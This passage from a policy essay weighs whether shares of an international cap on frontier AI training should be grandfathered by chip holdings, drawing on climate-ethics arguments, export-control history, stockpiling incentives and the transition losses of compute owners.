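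Most people accept some imposed risks, such as the danger drivers pose to pedestrians. But most drivers are also pedestrians at times, the law makes them carry insurance, and the worst accident one driver can cause is limited. Frontier training lacks at least the last two of these features. Anthropic admitted in its S-1 that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bloomberg valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026. If its models caused $10 trillion of damage, the company's entire value would cover less than a tenth of it, and no payment could compensate the people killed.

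Some chip owners sincerely doubt that the danger is serious, as Trump did in September. If they are right, states have little reason to impose the cap. Their sincerity might excuse what they did earlier even if they are wrong, but states can't base a limit on the opinion of whoever worries least. Reasonable doubt about the danger could justify a looser cap, which would help every developer, whatever chips it owned.

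The objection doesn't apply to harmless training. Training a small model to recognize birdsong puts nobody in danger, so a biologist can legitimately expect to go on doing it. The objection is also weaker for shares *under* a cap. If states have set the total at a level they consider safe enough, a company that trains within its allowance is no longer imposing a risk that they have ruled out. Anyone who asks for a larger or smaller share of that total then has to justify it separately.

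Labs can also argue at present that if one of them stopped training, its competitors would carry on. This excuse, like the similar one for individual emitters, no longer holds once a cap binds everybody.

### Whose expectation is it?

A training run involves many people with different plans, though the discussion so far has considered only the chip owner's expectation. If a lab that rents chips has promised to pay whether or not it can train with them, the cap doesn't reduce the cloud company's income until the lab runs short of money. Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments are about six times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reports it has on hand, so a deep cut in its business could soon reduce its suppliers' income too.

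States have a weaker claim than firms, as Lazou argues about fossil fuels, because no higher authority misled them. American policy also makes it awkward for Washington to demand that others respect established plans. According to Business Standard, days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese developers who relied on rented chips abroad had also made plans, and if American plans create a claim to continued training, theirs should too.

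A state can still speak for its people, and their interests are probably the most important ones behind a firm's complaint. Only people suffer when a company's plans fail. An engineer loses her job, a retired teacher's pension shrinks, or a town that borrowed to build roads for a data center loses the taxes it had counted on. Savers may own AI companies without having chosen to, through funds that buy every share in an index, so it would be harsh to tell them they should have read a 335-page filing.

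But few of these people expected uncapped training itself. The teacher expects a pension, whether the returns come from AI or supermarkets. The engineer needs work and might be just as happy doing safety research. A hospital that uses a model expects it to keep working, which requires no new training. These expectations give governments a reason to protect jobs, pensions and existing services. Many of the people closest to the work also want less training, since the signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter were all employees of frontier AI companies.

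The number of people who depend on a company also has little to do with how many chips it owns. Suppose two companies each own a million H100-equivalents, but one employs 50,000 people and the other employs 500. If a company's claim came from its workers' expectations, the first company's claim would be a hundred times as large, yet grandfathering would treat the two identically.

### Promises made by one government

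If the American government had given its companies a clear and lasting assurance, it would owe them something for breaking it. China and Malaysia would not, because they didn't give the assurance, had no say in it, and on Brown's test bear no responsibility for what the companies came to expect.

International law follows a similar principle. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, even a treaty between two countries creates no obligations for a third country without its consent. A government's promise to its own companies has even less standing. A state that joins a treaty may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it, so the United States could not accept a cap and then cite commitments at home to justify exceeding it.

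Public declarations can bind the country that makes them. In 1974, the International Court of Justice ruled that France had to keep its word after announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it had intended to commit itself. Trump's statement in Shenzhen seems too vague to meet that standard, and even if it did, it would bind only the United States, not the countries whose leaders were listening.

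*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. American companies' belief that they would always be free to train gives China no reason to accept one.

In the 100-unit example, an even hybrid gives the United States 46 units. If Washington had promised its companies 60, it would have to settle the 14-unit shortfall with them rather than take those units from the rest of the world. If China had also promised its companies 60, the two countries alone would need 120 units, more than the entire 100. If such promises bound other states, every government would have a reason to make the largest promise it could just before negotiations began.

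## Does grandfathering reward those who bought first?

Grandfathering would give the largest shares to whoever had the most chips on the base date, and many of those owners would be ahead because they bought early. Critics can object that this would turn a head start into a lasting privilege, penalize those who held back, and give buyers who saw the rule coming a reason to stockpile chips.

### A permanent head start

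The philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks being first gives nobody a claim to continue. In *Adaptation, Mitigation, and Justice* (2005), he calls the idea of dividing emission permits according to existing emissions implausible. In his example, you and I own some land together, and I put a large herd on it before you can afford any cows. When you buy a few, some of mine have to leave, and I demand compensation for being slightly less rich. You would be right to refuse, because you didn't give up your share of the land by being too poor to use it.

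Bovens and Knight both give early use some moral weight, even if other concerns outweigh it. Jamieson doubts that it creates even a presumption in favor of early users. In his view, the present pattern of emissions mostly reflects which countries developed first.

He also answers incumbents who say they would make the best use of the permits. He agrees that permits should go where they do the most good, but a market would achieve that. If you could farm my land better than I do, you have a reason to buy it, but I have no reason to give it to you. Likewise, if a leading lab can get more out of a unit of training than its competitors, it can afford to outbid them.

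The cow example is less decisive for AI than it looks, because it begins with joint ownership. A chip owner can deny that anyone owned the world's capacity for safe training before states capped it. But then the incumbents didn't own it either, so this reply gives them no stronger claim than anyone else has.

A permanent share would also outlast the chips it was based on. If companies replace their servers after six years, none of the hardware that states counted in 2026 would still be running in 2033, but its owners would keep their allowances. Caney's worry that grandfathering would trap poor countries in poverty is similarly about how long the advantage lasts.

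Someone can reject grandfathering without supporting equal shares. Jamieson supports equal shares of emissions, but Caney argues that people need different amounts of energy, for example because they live somewhere cold or depend on medical equipment. Caney favors equality in general but objects to applying it to emissions in isolation. A country that is short of hospitals might rather have money or cheap access to existing models than an equal share of the training allowed under the cap.

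### The price of holding back

Suppose two labs each have 20 units of chips when their leaders declare that AI is moving too fast. One lab then stops buying for a year, while the other expands at the same rate as the world's stock, which recently grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The second lab ends up with 52 units. If states then grandfather holdings, the cautious lab gets 28 percent of the two labs' combined allowances instead of half.

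Similarly, Japan worked hard to save energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Kyoto Protocol's baseline then gave it less than half the emissions allowance per person that the United States received.

Grandfathering would discourage the caution that supporters of a cap want, even before any treaty existed. The heads of leading labs have called for a slower pace, but a lab that expected grandfathering would know that slowing down first could shrink its share for as long as the cap lasted.

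However, a small fleet is poor evidence of restraint. Its owner may have been cautious, short of money or not much interested in AI, and after a treaty any such owner would presumably claim to have been cautious. States could make an exception for a lab that had publicly announced a freeze on purchases and kept to it, but few labs would qualify.

A lab that bought chips but decided against a big training run would keep its full share if states based allocations on chips owned, but would lose out if they based them on past training. Bovens's argument supports counting past training, so a scheme built on it would be especially hard on developers that had the means to train and chose not to.

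### Buying chips to be counted

Suppose three parties own 87, 10 and 3 chips, 100 in total, and the cap is 50 allowances. Everyone knows that the count will take place next month. A party that buys one more chip increases both its own holdings *h* and the total *H*, so its allowance rises by

**C × (h + 1)/(H + 1) − C × h/H = C × (H − h) / (H × (H + 1))**

| Buyer's holdings | Allowance without the extra chip | Allowance with it | Gain |
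|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 43.50 | 43.56 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 0.48 |

The cap is still 50, so the other parties lose whatever the buyer gains. When the party with 10 chips buys one more, the largest party loses about 0.43 of an allowance and the smallest about 0.015. If all three parties double their fleets, they pay for 100 more chips in total and each gets the same allowance as before.

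The largest party gains so little because it already has most of the allowances that a purchase could win. But if allowances went directly to the many firms that own the American chips, those firms would have more reason to stockpile than the United States does as a whole. A firm with 17 chips would gain 0.41 of an allowance by buying another, largely at the expense of other American firms.

Economists have a standard model of such contests, in which each party pays for a bigger slice of a fixed prize. If *V* is the value of all the allowances and *n* equal parties compete for them, they keep buying until the net cost of their chips reaches

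**V × (n − 1)/n**

Five equal firms competing for allowances worth $100 billion would therefore spend $80 billion trying to win them. The model is crude because it assumes that every chip would lose money without the allowance it brings, and that factories can supply any number of chips at a constant price. Demand for inference is currently high and chips are scarce, so a rush to buy before the base date might mostly raise chip prices. Much of the allowances' value would then go to chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC.

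There is no clear evidence that anyone is already buying chips to get a larger share of a future cap, and such buying would be hard to distinguish from ordinary demand. But buyers do respond to restrictions they see coming. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of American chip controls, reports that slowness in closing loopholes let China stockpile high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. China was guarding against losing supplies, but a deadline for counting chips would give companies a similar reason to buy early.

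Chips bought to raise the count would also still exist after the cap began. A government that wanted to cheat would have more chips to do it with, and if the treaty collapsed, the race would resume with larger fleets than before.

### How early should the base date be?

A base date in the past removes the incentive to stockpile, because chips bought now would not count toward the grandfathered amount. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear tests worked this way. But an early date ignores everything people have done since.

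This question arose in Alaska, where a federal quota system for halibut and sablefish began in 1995. The system gave initial shares only to people who had owned or leased boats that landed those fish between 1988 and 1990. Fishers who had worked in the years after 1990 sued. In 1996, a federal appeals court upheld the dates, though it thought the delay was close to unreasonable. It recognized that counting later years would have given people a reason to put money and time into fishing just to earn a bigger quota.

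For AI chips, even a short delay leaves out a lot. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a base date before the cap takes effect would include at most these shares of the computing power in existence when it does:

| Base date | Share of computing power it would include |
|---|---|
| Six months before the cap | 62% |
| One year before | 38% |
| Two years before | 15% |
| Three years before | 6% |

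Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would make the older dates even worse.

If every fleet grows at the same rate, leaving out new chips changes no one's share. An early base date reduces the shares only of those whose compute has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in 2024 and 2025, while Emberson's rate implies that the world's grew nearly elevenfold. If states count the compute that a developer uses, moving the base date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2023 would therefore cut OpenAI's share by about a third. The combined share of the five biggest owners would also be smaller, because it rose over those two years.

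An early date can also reward parties that have since stopped developing AI. A company that closed its AI lab in 2025 would still get an allowance based on a 2024 count and could sell it. Jamieson makes a similar complaint about Russia's surplus allowances under Kyoto, which other countries could buy and use to emit more. If the training cap were set at a safe level, the total would stay safe after such a sale, but the company would get a windfall.

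States could try a date just before they announced the rule, but keeping the plan secret would be difficult, and a stock growing 2.6-fold a year increases by about 8 percent every month. They could also average holdings over several years. If holdings on three annual dates counted equally, a chip bought in time for only the last would add about a third as much to its owner's allowance as one held on all three.

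Other allocation rules can use base dates too. Jamieson wants equal emission rights per person, but based on each country's population in 1990, so that governments can't get more permits by encouraging larger families. But a population count is much harder to inflate quickly than a chip count, and it can still be roughly right after several years.

### Chips that Chinese companies could not buy

Unlike Jamieson's neighbor, who had no cows because he couldn't afford them, many Chinese companies could afford advanced AI chips, but the American government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department said at the time that China was using advanced computing to develop military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses.

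The controls also had a competitive purpose. Rhodium Group describes the Biden administration's policy as "freeze-in-place". The government held China to a fixed level of chip performance and tightened the limits over time to make the American lead in AI as wide as possible. IFP likewise argues that restricting powerful chips is the best way to maximize the American advantage in compute in the short term.

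The US export controls affected training most. In late 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20, a chip designed to comply with them. It had too little computing power to be well suited to training large models, but plenty of memory for running them. The Trump administration restricted even the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to license sales again. A Chinese company could therefore have a sizable business serving customers and still lack the chips for training, which is what the cap would divide up.

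By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. Domestic chips have not made up the difference, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. IFP argues that this is partly because American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale.

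China's government is also responsible for some of the shortfall. Rhodium Group points to Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically rule out the H20, and to Beijing's wish to move developers onto Chinese hardware. China can't blame others for the absence of chips that its own government turned away.

Smuggled chips complicate the count further. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median figure would be roughly a third of China's compute and a little over 3 percent of the world's. Counting these chips under a treaty would reward people for breaking American law, but excluding them would in effect let American export controls determine how much China could claim.

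Until recently, Chinese companies could usually avoid the problem lawfully by renting compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China. On November 15, the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule to close this route. It argued that remote access let companies get around limits on exporting the same hardware, and that others could exploit the technology in ways that threaten American security.

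Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since November 19, companies have needed a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" compute to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the threshold for some of this access is 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance, or only about 750 H100s. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

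The rule also affects countries that the United States has not accused of being military rivals. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that the chips could end up elsewhere, but it excludes many purchases by American-headquartered companies. An American company building in Malaysia may therefore get its chips without a license while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. If a later treaty counted chips by ownership, this rule could explain some of the difference between the two companies' counts.

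### Counting an advantage gained by excluding a rival

Even if the security case for the controls is entirely sound, that doesn't make the resulting holdings a fair basis for dividing a cap. If the authorities around a lake suspect one fisher of smuggling weapons, they may be right to keep her boat in the harbor. But if they later hand out permanent fishing quotas in proportion to past catches, she gets nothing, and a precaution against smuggling permanently bars her from fishing. If she is still dangerous, the authorities can argue for a small quota on that ground, and she can ask what inspections would satisfy them.

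Similarly, a government that thinks Chinese training would be particularly dangerous can argue for a smaller Chinese allowance whatever rule applies to everyone else. It would have to say what the danger is and whether the treaty's inspections deal with it. Grandfathering would lower China's share without anyone having to make that case, and the share would stay low even if the danger passed.

If a government's aim was to get as far ahead as possible, counting the resulting chips toward its allowance would also create a bad incentive. In the example with 87, 10 and 3 chips, the largest party gains only 0.06 of an allowance by buying another chip. If it instead keeps the party with 10 from having one of its chips, its allowance rises from 43.50 to 43.94, nearly seven times the gain from buying one. If it also acquires that chip itself, it gains half an allowance. A government that expected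 grandfathering would therefore have a reason to tighten export controls just before the base date, and its rivals would have a reason to withhold whatever they could in return.

An American official might reply that a country need not sell to anyone it distrusts, and that refusing to sell takes nothing the buyer already owns. This is a reasonable defense of a refusal to sell one's own products. It is less convincing for controls that stop others from selling theirs, such as limits on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, or for a rule that discourages a data center in a third country from renting to Chinese customers.

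The reply also defends possession of the chips, which a cap would not take away. It doesn't establish the innocent history that Bovens's argument for a share requires.

Correcting the figures would be difficult. A base date before October 2022 would predate the controls, but at the growth rates Epoch AI reports, it would capture less than 1 percent of the computing power in use at the start of 2027. States could instead try to estimate what Chinese companies would have bought, but they would have to guess how many chips Nvidia could have supplied, what American companies would then have gone without and how much Beijing itself would have restricted purchases. Negotiators could argue about that for years. Giving holdings less weight in the formula would reduce the effect of every distortion in them without requiring such an estimate.

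### Could early buyers have known?

A company that bought chips in 2021 could not have been stockpiling them to have them grandfathered, because no government had yet proposed a cap. But its head start can become an unfair privilege even if nobody planned it.

Jamieson discusses a similar excuse for past emissions. He imagines that his mother grazed her cows on the common land when neither his family nor the neighbors thought of it as property or realized that grazing would wear it out. He finds it implausible that what she did in ignorance is as bad as his knowingly keeping the neighbors off the land today. Some people would say he still owes the neighbors something because he benefited from her grazing. But he thinks many would accept that he has done enough if he now recognizes their equal right to the land and pays for any extra cows.

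In this example, ignorance reduces what the heir owes for the past but doesn't give him a right to a larger herd. Similarly, in the earlier example of Neumayer's rule, a country entitled to 4 units by population received only 2 because of its emissions debt. If its past emissions were excusable, it might get the full 4, but the excuse would not raise its allowance to 87.

The incumbents' defense that they could not have foreseen a cap supports latecomers equally well. If nobody in 2021 could have known that a cap was coming, then nobody could have known that buying few chips would mean a small allowance. A company that spent its money on better software instead had no warning that it was giving up a right to train.

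People who accept the excuse for emissions often say it began to weaken in 1990, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report that year. Another possible date is June 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that it was 99 percent probable that global warming had begun. Meyer and Sanklecha use the panel's 1995 report. Jamieson sees "no magic in 1990" and would accept another reference year. The choice makes little difference to total emissions, since global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by less than a tenth between 1988 and 1995.

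Possible dates for when AI buyers should have known a cap might come range from the call for a moratorium in March 2023 to the lab leaders' call for a slowdown in September 2026. Even at 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's AI compute would have increased about 28-fold between those dates, so a dispute over the date would affect nearly all the compute that existed by the later one.

It also matters what the buyers didn't know. Jamieson's mother didn't know she was doing any harm, whereas a chip buyer may only have been unaware that a limit was coming. A factory owner who knows his solvent is poisoning a river, but expects the government to do nothing, doesn't have the mother's excuse. A lab that warned the public about catastrophic risks while it bought more chips is closer to the factory owner, though a company that bought chips to recommend videos may be closer to the mother.

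### Shares that shrink over time

Incumbents could answer the complaint about permanence by accepting an advantage that expires. Caney describes such a view, which he associates with the climate campaigner Aubrey Meyer. Those who have emitted more than an equal share would keep a larger share for a short period, and everyone would then move toward equality. Knight observes that grandfathering makes up a large part of actual emissions-control systems. A plan like Meyer's still contains some grandfathering, because present emissions determine where each country starts.

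How much this helps latecomers depends on the schedule. In the hybrid formula, the weight on holdings, *w*, would start at 1 and fall, and population would get the remaining weight. The table assumes that the United States has 87 percent of the world's AI compute, the AI Futures Project's figure, and that the cap is 100 units a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. The last column shows the value of an extra chip held on the base date, relative to its value under a permanent share.

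| Weight on holdings | American allowances over ten years | Reward for stockpiling |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 870 | 100% |
| Starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year | 497 | 55% |
| Starts at 1 and halves every year | 206 | 20% |
| 0 from the start | 40 | None |

A steady decline over ten years would still give the United States almost half of all the training in the decade. Most of that training would come early, when the advantage might matter most, because companies can use their early models to help develop later ones. AI changes so fast that ten years of privilege may not differ much from permanent privilege. Halving the weight every year would be much fairer to latecomers and would remove most of the incentive to stockpile.

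Latecomers would also have to trust the incumbents to stay in the treaty as their shares fell. An incumbent could receive 87 units in the first year, withdraw in the fourth, when it would still be receiving 62 under the slow schedule, and keep every model it had trained by then. Latecomers therefore have good reason to insist that the biggest reductions come first.

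## Should owners' losses be met with a larger share, money or time?

Governments could help owners adjust to a cap by giving them a larger share that shrinks over the years. They could also pay owners, give them notice, or leave them to bear the loss. Even if owners have a legitimate expectation, that wouldn't determine which option governments should choose, because they would only have to take the expectation into account. If a council closes a market where traders legitimately expected to stay, it might find them stalls elsewhere, pay their moving costs, or wait until the end of the season.

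The best argument for a larger share is based on hardship rather than expectations. In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, Knight (2013) argues that people with high emissions usually suffer more when they cut to any given lower level, and that this is a reason to let them emit somewhat more than others.

### Two rich people and ten tonnes

Knight imagines two equally rich people. High emits 10 tonnes a year and Low emits 5, and together they have to get down to 10. If each may emit 5 tonnes, High has to halve her emissions while Low changes nothing. Knight suggests giving High 6 tonnes and Low 4. High still cuts four times as much as Low, but he thinks the two would very likely be better off in total than under an equal split.

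He doesn't calculate their hardship, but we get exactly his numbers if we assume that hardship grows with the square of the fraction someone has to cut. Cutting by half is then four times as bad as cutting by a quarter.

| Tonnes for High and Low | High's cut | Low's cut | Total hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (equal shares) | 50% | 0% | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 6.67 and 3.33 (full grandfathering) | 33% | 33% | 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.22 |
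| 6 and 4 (Knight) | 40% | 20% | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 |

On this assumption, no split of the 10 tonnes does better than 6 and 4, which corresponds to a weight *w* of 0.6 on past emissions in the hybrid formula. The argument for giving High more than 5 tonnes depends entirely on how hard it is for her to adapt. If she could switch to clean energy without any trouble, there would be no reason to give her the extra tonne.

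Knight then adds a third person, Poor, who gains more from an extra tonne than either of the others. If Poor and High had to share 10 tonnes, he suggests 6 for Poor and 4 for High. If Poor shared them with Low instead, he suggests 7 for Poor and 3 for Low. Poor gets the larger share both times because of greater need. Of the two rich people, High still gets one tonne more than Low because she is used to high emissions. This answers critics who say grandfathering deprives the poor, since they are objecting to a rule that considers only past emissions.

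Knight expects his argument to matter mainly between rich countries, because poor countries should first get whatever emissions they need to develop. In 2009, Australians emitted 18.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and Germans 9, although their incomes were similar. Limiting both to 6 tonnes would cut Australia's emissions by 67 percent and Germany's by 33 percent. Knight would prefer something like 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, which would cut each country's emissions by about 56 percent and so amount to practically full grandfathering between the two.

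Applied to a training cap, this might give the United States a somewhat larger share per person than Italy or South Korea, which are rich but have few chips. It would hardly justify taking training from Indonesia if Indonesians would benefit from it. If states set the cap at the present level of training, nobody would have to cut back at first, so the only loss comparable to High's hardship would be the growth companies had planned.

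### Does it matter who chose the expensive life?

Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, but many people think its distribution matters more. Knight argues that these people should also accept moderate grandfathering.

High may need 6 tonnes to live as well as Low does on 4, which matters to someone who wants people to be equally well off. If High lives where everybody drives and Low lives near a good train line, equal emission rights could also leave her unable to get to work, a concern for anyone who gives priority to the worst off. She could buy permits from Low, but then she would have less money than he does.

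Others think justice only requires that everyone have enough. Whether this helps High depends on what "enough" means. If it means being content with one's life, a steep cut may push High below the threshold while Low stays above it. If it only means escaping desperate poverty, both stay well above the threshold and High gets no extra help. Knight replies that people who set the threshold so low usually need a further principle for dividing what remains, and that this principle may well favor High.

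A harder problem is that some people choose their expensive habits. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately develops an expensive taste, which in Knight's version is for vintage claret. It would be odd to give Louis extra money so that he could be as happy as people who drink beer. Knight agrees, but he doubts that most high emitters are like Louis. They didn't choose their upbringing, few of them understood climate change before the 1990s, and many can't give up driving without moving house or losing their job.

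The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that people can't claim compensation for losing advantages they should have recognized as obviously illegitimate. As Knight reports, Gosseries compares high emitters to men who benefited from workplace discrimination against women. When the discrimination ends, it would be absurd for the men to demand compensation from the women. Gosseries would therefore accept grandfathering only as a transitional measure, or for emissions before 1995.

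Knight accepts the example but draws a different lesson from it. The men as a group owe the women something, but some men lose more than others, perhaps because they had built their careers around promotions they will no longer get. It could be fair for these men to bear less of the burden and for luckier men to bear more. Knight likens High to one of the harder-hit men, so Low, not Poor, should make up the difference. Knight adds that an economy as a whole can be obviously unjust even if it isn't obvious that each commuter is doing wrong.

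Knight's reply works much better for commuters than for companies. A lab that orders a million chips has lawyers, forecasters and a choice of what to buy, so it is more like Louis than like a commuter. Knight's argument is also about people, and a company has no welfare of its own. But his point about sharing the burden within the advantaged group still applies. If incumbents together have to make room for latecomers, those that can adapt easily could give up more than those that can't.

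Even Knight's argument doesn't strictly require a larger share. In a footnote, he uses "emission rights" to include the means of buying them if trading is allowed. High could then have 5 tonnes and enough money to buy a sixth.

### What can a chip earn if it can't train?

Chip owners are in a better position than High if their chips can earn nearly as much running finished models for customers. Their losses would depend mainly on how long the chips stay useful and what customers will pay.

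Companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. He thought two or three years was more realistic.

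In the same month, Michael Intrator, the head of the cloud company CoreWeave, said all its A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, had customers. He said that when a contract for some H100s ended, another customer took them at 95 percent of the original price. Intrator has an obvious interest in saying this, but an old chip still has value if someone pays to rent it.

Rents can also fall quickly. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in 2023, and by late 2024 some providers were charging around $2. At $2 an hour, a chip rented for 85 percent of the year brings in just under $15,000 before electricity and other costs.

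A cap would push down the rent for compute, because many developers would be looking for customers for their idle chips at once. Suppose the five leading developers divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, half for R&D and half for inference, and a cap covering all R&D cut the R&D half by 70 percent. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, this would free about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, increasing the compute available for everything else by about 16 percent. The world's total stock has recently grown by that much every two months, so customers would probably find uses for the extra chips. However, some of their demand comes from the appeal of new models, which a cap would slow down.

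### One company's loss

Consider a company with a million H100-equivalents, half of which train models while the other half serve customers. Assume that:

- each chip earns $10,000 a year after running costs in either use, and has four years left;
- once the cap begins, a chip that serves customers earns only $8,000, because so many others are doing the same;
- training still earns $10,000 per chip, so permission to train on one chip for a year is worth $2,000;
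- interest doesn't matter.

| What happens to the 500,000 training chips | Loss on them | Loss on the chips already serving customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | $20 billion | None | $20 billion |
| They all serve customers | $4 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| A free allowance lets 150,000 go on training, and the rest serve customers | $2.8 billion | $4 billion | $6.8 billion |

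Without the cap, the million chips would have earned $40 billion over the four years. The cap costs the company $20 billion if it can't use the training chips for other work, and $8 billion if it can. Of that $8 billion, $4 billion comes from lower prices on chips that were never used for training. Customers gain that $4 billion, and governments don't normally compensate businesses when competition lowers their prices.

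The numbers would be worse for a site designed solely for training. It might be far from customers, or have an expensive network that lets tens of thousands of chips work on one model, which inference mostly doesn't need. A new lab with no product could be close to the first row of the table.

The value of a free allowance depends on how scarce training becomes, which has little to do with what its holder lost on old chips. In the example, the allowance is worth $300 million a year, or $1.2 billion over the four years the chips have left. But if more companies want to train under a fixed cap, the price of permission will rise. If the price doubled every year, the allowance would bring in $4.5 billion over those four years, which is more than the entire loss on the training chips. It would bring in another $4.8 billion in the fifth year, after the company had scrapped the chips.

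The chips may also be the smaller part of what a leading lab loses, since it may have hoped that its next model would put it far ahead of its rivals. But Lazou's account covers only wasted spending, so that disappointed hope wouldn't count.

### Why relief can encourage the wrong data centers

Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks governments should usually be reluctant to protect investors from changes in the law. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares this protection to government compensation for flood damage. The risk of a flood gives people a reason to build less on low ground. If they know the government will pay for the damage, they build too much there, because they keep the profits and pass on the losses. He argues that a change in the law affects investors in much the same way, so a company that expects relief if its product turns out to be harmful will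 produce too much of it.

The same thing could happen with data centers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a training cap. It can build a site that is good only for training, or spend an extra $500 million on one that it could easily convert to inference. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| | Training only | Convertible |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10.5 |
| Profit without a cap | 3 | 2.5 |
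| Profit with a cap | −6 | −1.5 |
| Average profit if the company bears its losses | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average profit if the government repays all losses | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The company builds the convertible site if it has to bear its own losses, but the other one if it expects the government to repay them. In the second case, when the cap comes, taxpayers owe the company $6 billion for a site that nobody should have built.

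Investors can also protect themselves by buying insurance or owning small stakes in many companies. Kaplow's 1986 article *An economic analysis of legal transitions*, which built on earlier work by Michael Graetz, concluded that markets seem to deal with the risk of new laws more efficiently than government relief does. Adler's *Legal Transitions* credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom of its time. Big corporations usually have so many shareholders that a huge loss for the company is modest for most of its owners. A founder, or an engineer whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares, is less protected.

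Kaplow goes further when a product was dangerous all along but the government found out only later. In that case, he favors making companies pay for harm they did before the law changed. If the product becomes harmful later because circumstances change, he thinks it is enough to ban it from that point on. Most early training runs probably fall into the second group, since the models were too weak to do much damage. On this view, their developers would owe nothing for those runs, but they could not expect any help in the future either.

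Kaplow spells out two assumptions that limit the argument. The first is that the new law is a good one. If a cap were a mistake, relief that softened it would do good, and delaying it forever would be best. The second is that companies know the government's policy on relief in advance and that the government sticks to it. If officials always say there will be no bailout and then always provide one, nobody will believe them.

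States may well tighten a training cap several times, and what they do for owners the first time will affect what companies build before the second, even though it is too late to change what they built in 2024. Kaplow also points out that people who ask for relief rarely mention gains. If states loosened the cap and old chips doubled in value, their owners would presumably want to keep the gain.

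### The costs of changing over

Other writers are more sympathetic to people affected by a new rule. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) argues that laws should be more stable than they would be if lawmakers ignored what people had already done to comply. This is because adjusting to a new rule costs money, and the benefit is only the improvement on what the old rule had already achieved.

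Suppose the law made a factory install a filter that removes 90 percent of its soot, and a better filter now removes 95 percent. Installing the better filter there would cost as much as in a new factory, but would remove only another 5 percent of the soot instead of 95 percent. It may be sensible to require the better filter in new factories and let the old factory keep the one it has.

Shavell's argument could help the owner of an older data center with slightly outdated monitoring equipment. It gives much less support to anyone who wants a larger training allowance. Most chips can switch from training to inference without new hardware, so adjusting is fairly cheap. There has also been no earlier limit on training that provided most of the benefit, as the first filter did for the soot.

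### Helping people adapt

The political theorist Fergus Green thinks most theories of legal change push governments toward either protecting everyone from losses or leaving everyone to bear them. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?* (2019), Green defends a middle path, in which how much a government should help depends on people's wellbeing and on fairness. Reasons of either kind can favor the old arrangement or the reform, and some weigh more than others. Green argues that these reasons often support giving people the time and ability to adapt to new conditions.

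Under this approach, a government doesn't have to find out what anyone expected. An engineer who loses her job because of a training cap may need retraining whether or not she saw the cap coming. A cloud company that can find inference customers within a month may need no help, even if it believed nobody would ever limit training.

Green (2020), in *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, also argues against basing relief on expectations. According to Lazou's chapter for E-IR, one of his objections is that officials would have to investigate what people really believed, which would be intrusive and expensive for the government. Lazou replies that claimants could be made to prove their own case, which would let them decide what to disclose, and that the effort would be worthwhile when the sums were as large as those in the oil industry.

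For AI, they may both be right about different people. A few companies own most of the chips, and they have contracts, board papers and filings that show what they expected, so it would be reasonable to ask them to prove a claim worth billions. It would be unreasonable to ask for such proof from every technician, caterer and builder near a closed training site, and simpler to find out who needs work.

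A table in *Strategies and policies for 'just transitions' away from fossil fuels* (Climate Policy, 2019), by Green and Ajay Gambhir, sorts the possible kinds of help into four strategies. Governments can compensate those who lose, exempt them from the new rule, help them adjust, or provide broader support such as counseling and investment in their towns. Green and Gambhir list grandfathered permits under compensation, next to cash payments and tax cuts. For companies, the main form of help with adjustment is a conditional grant, such as money to upgrade a plant. The broader support is for people and communities.

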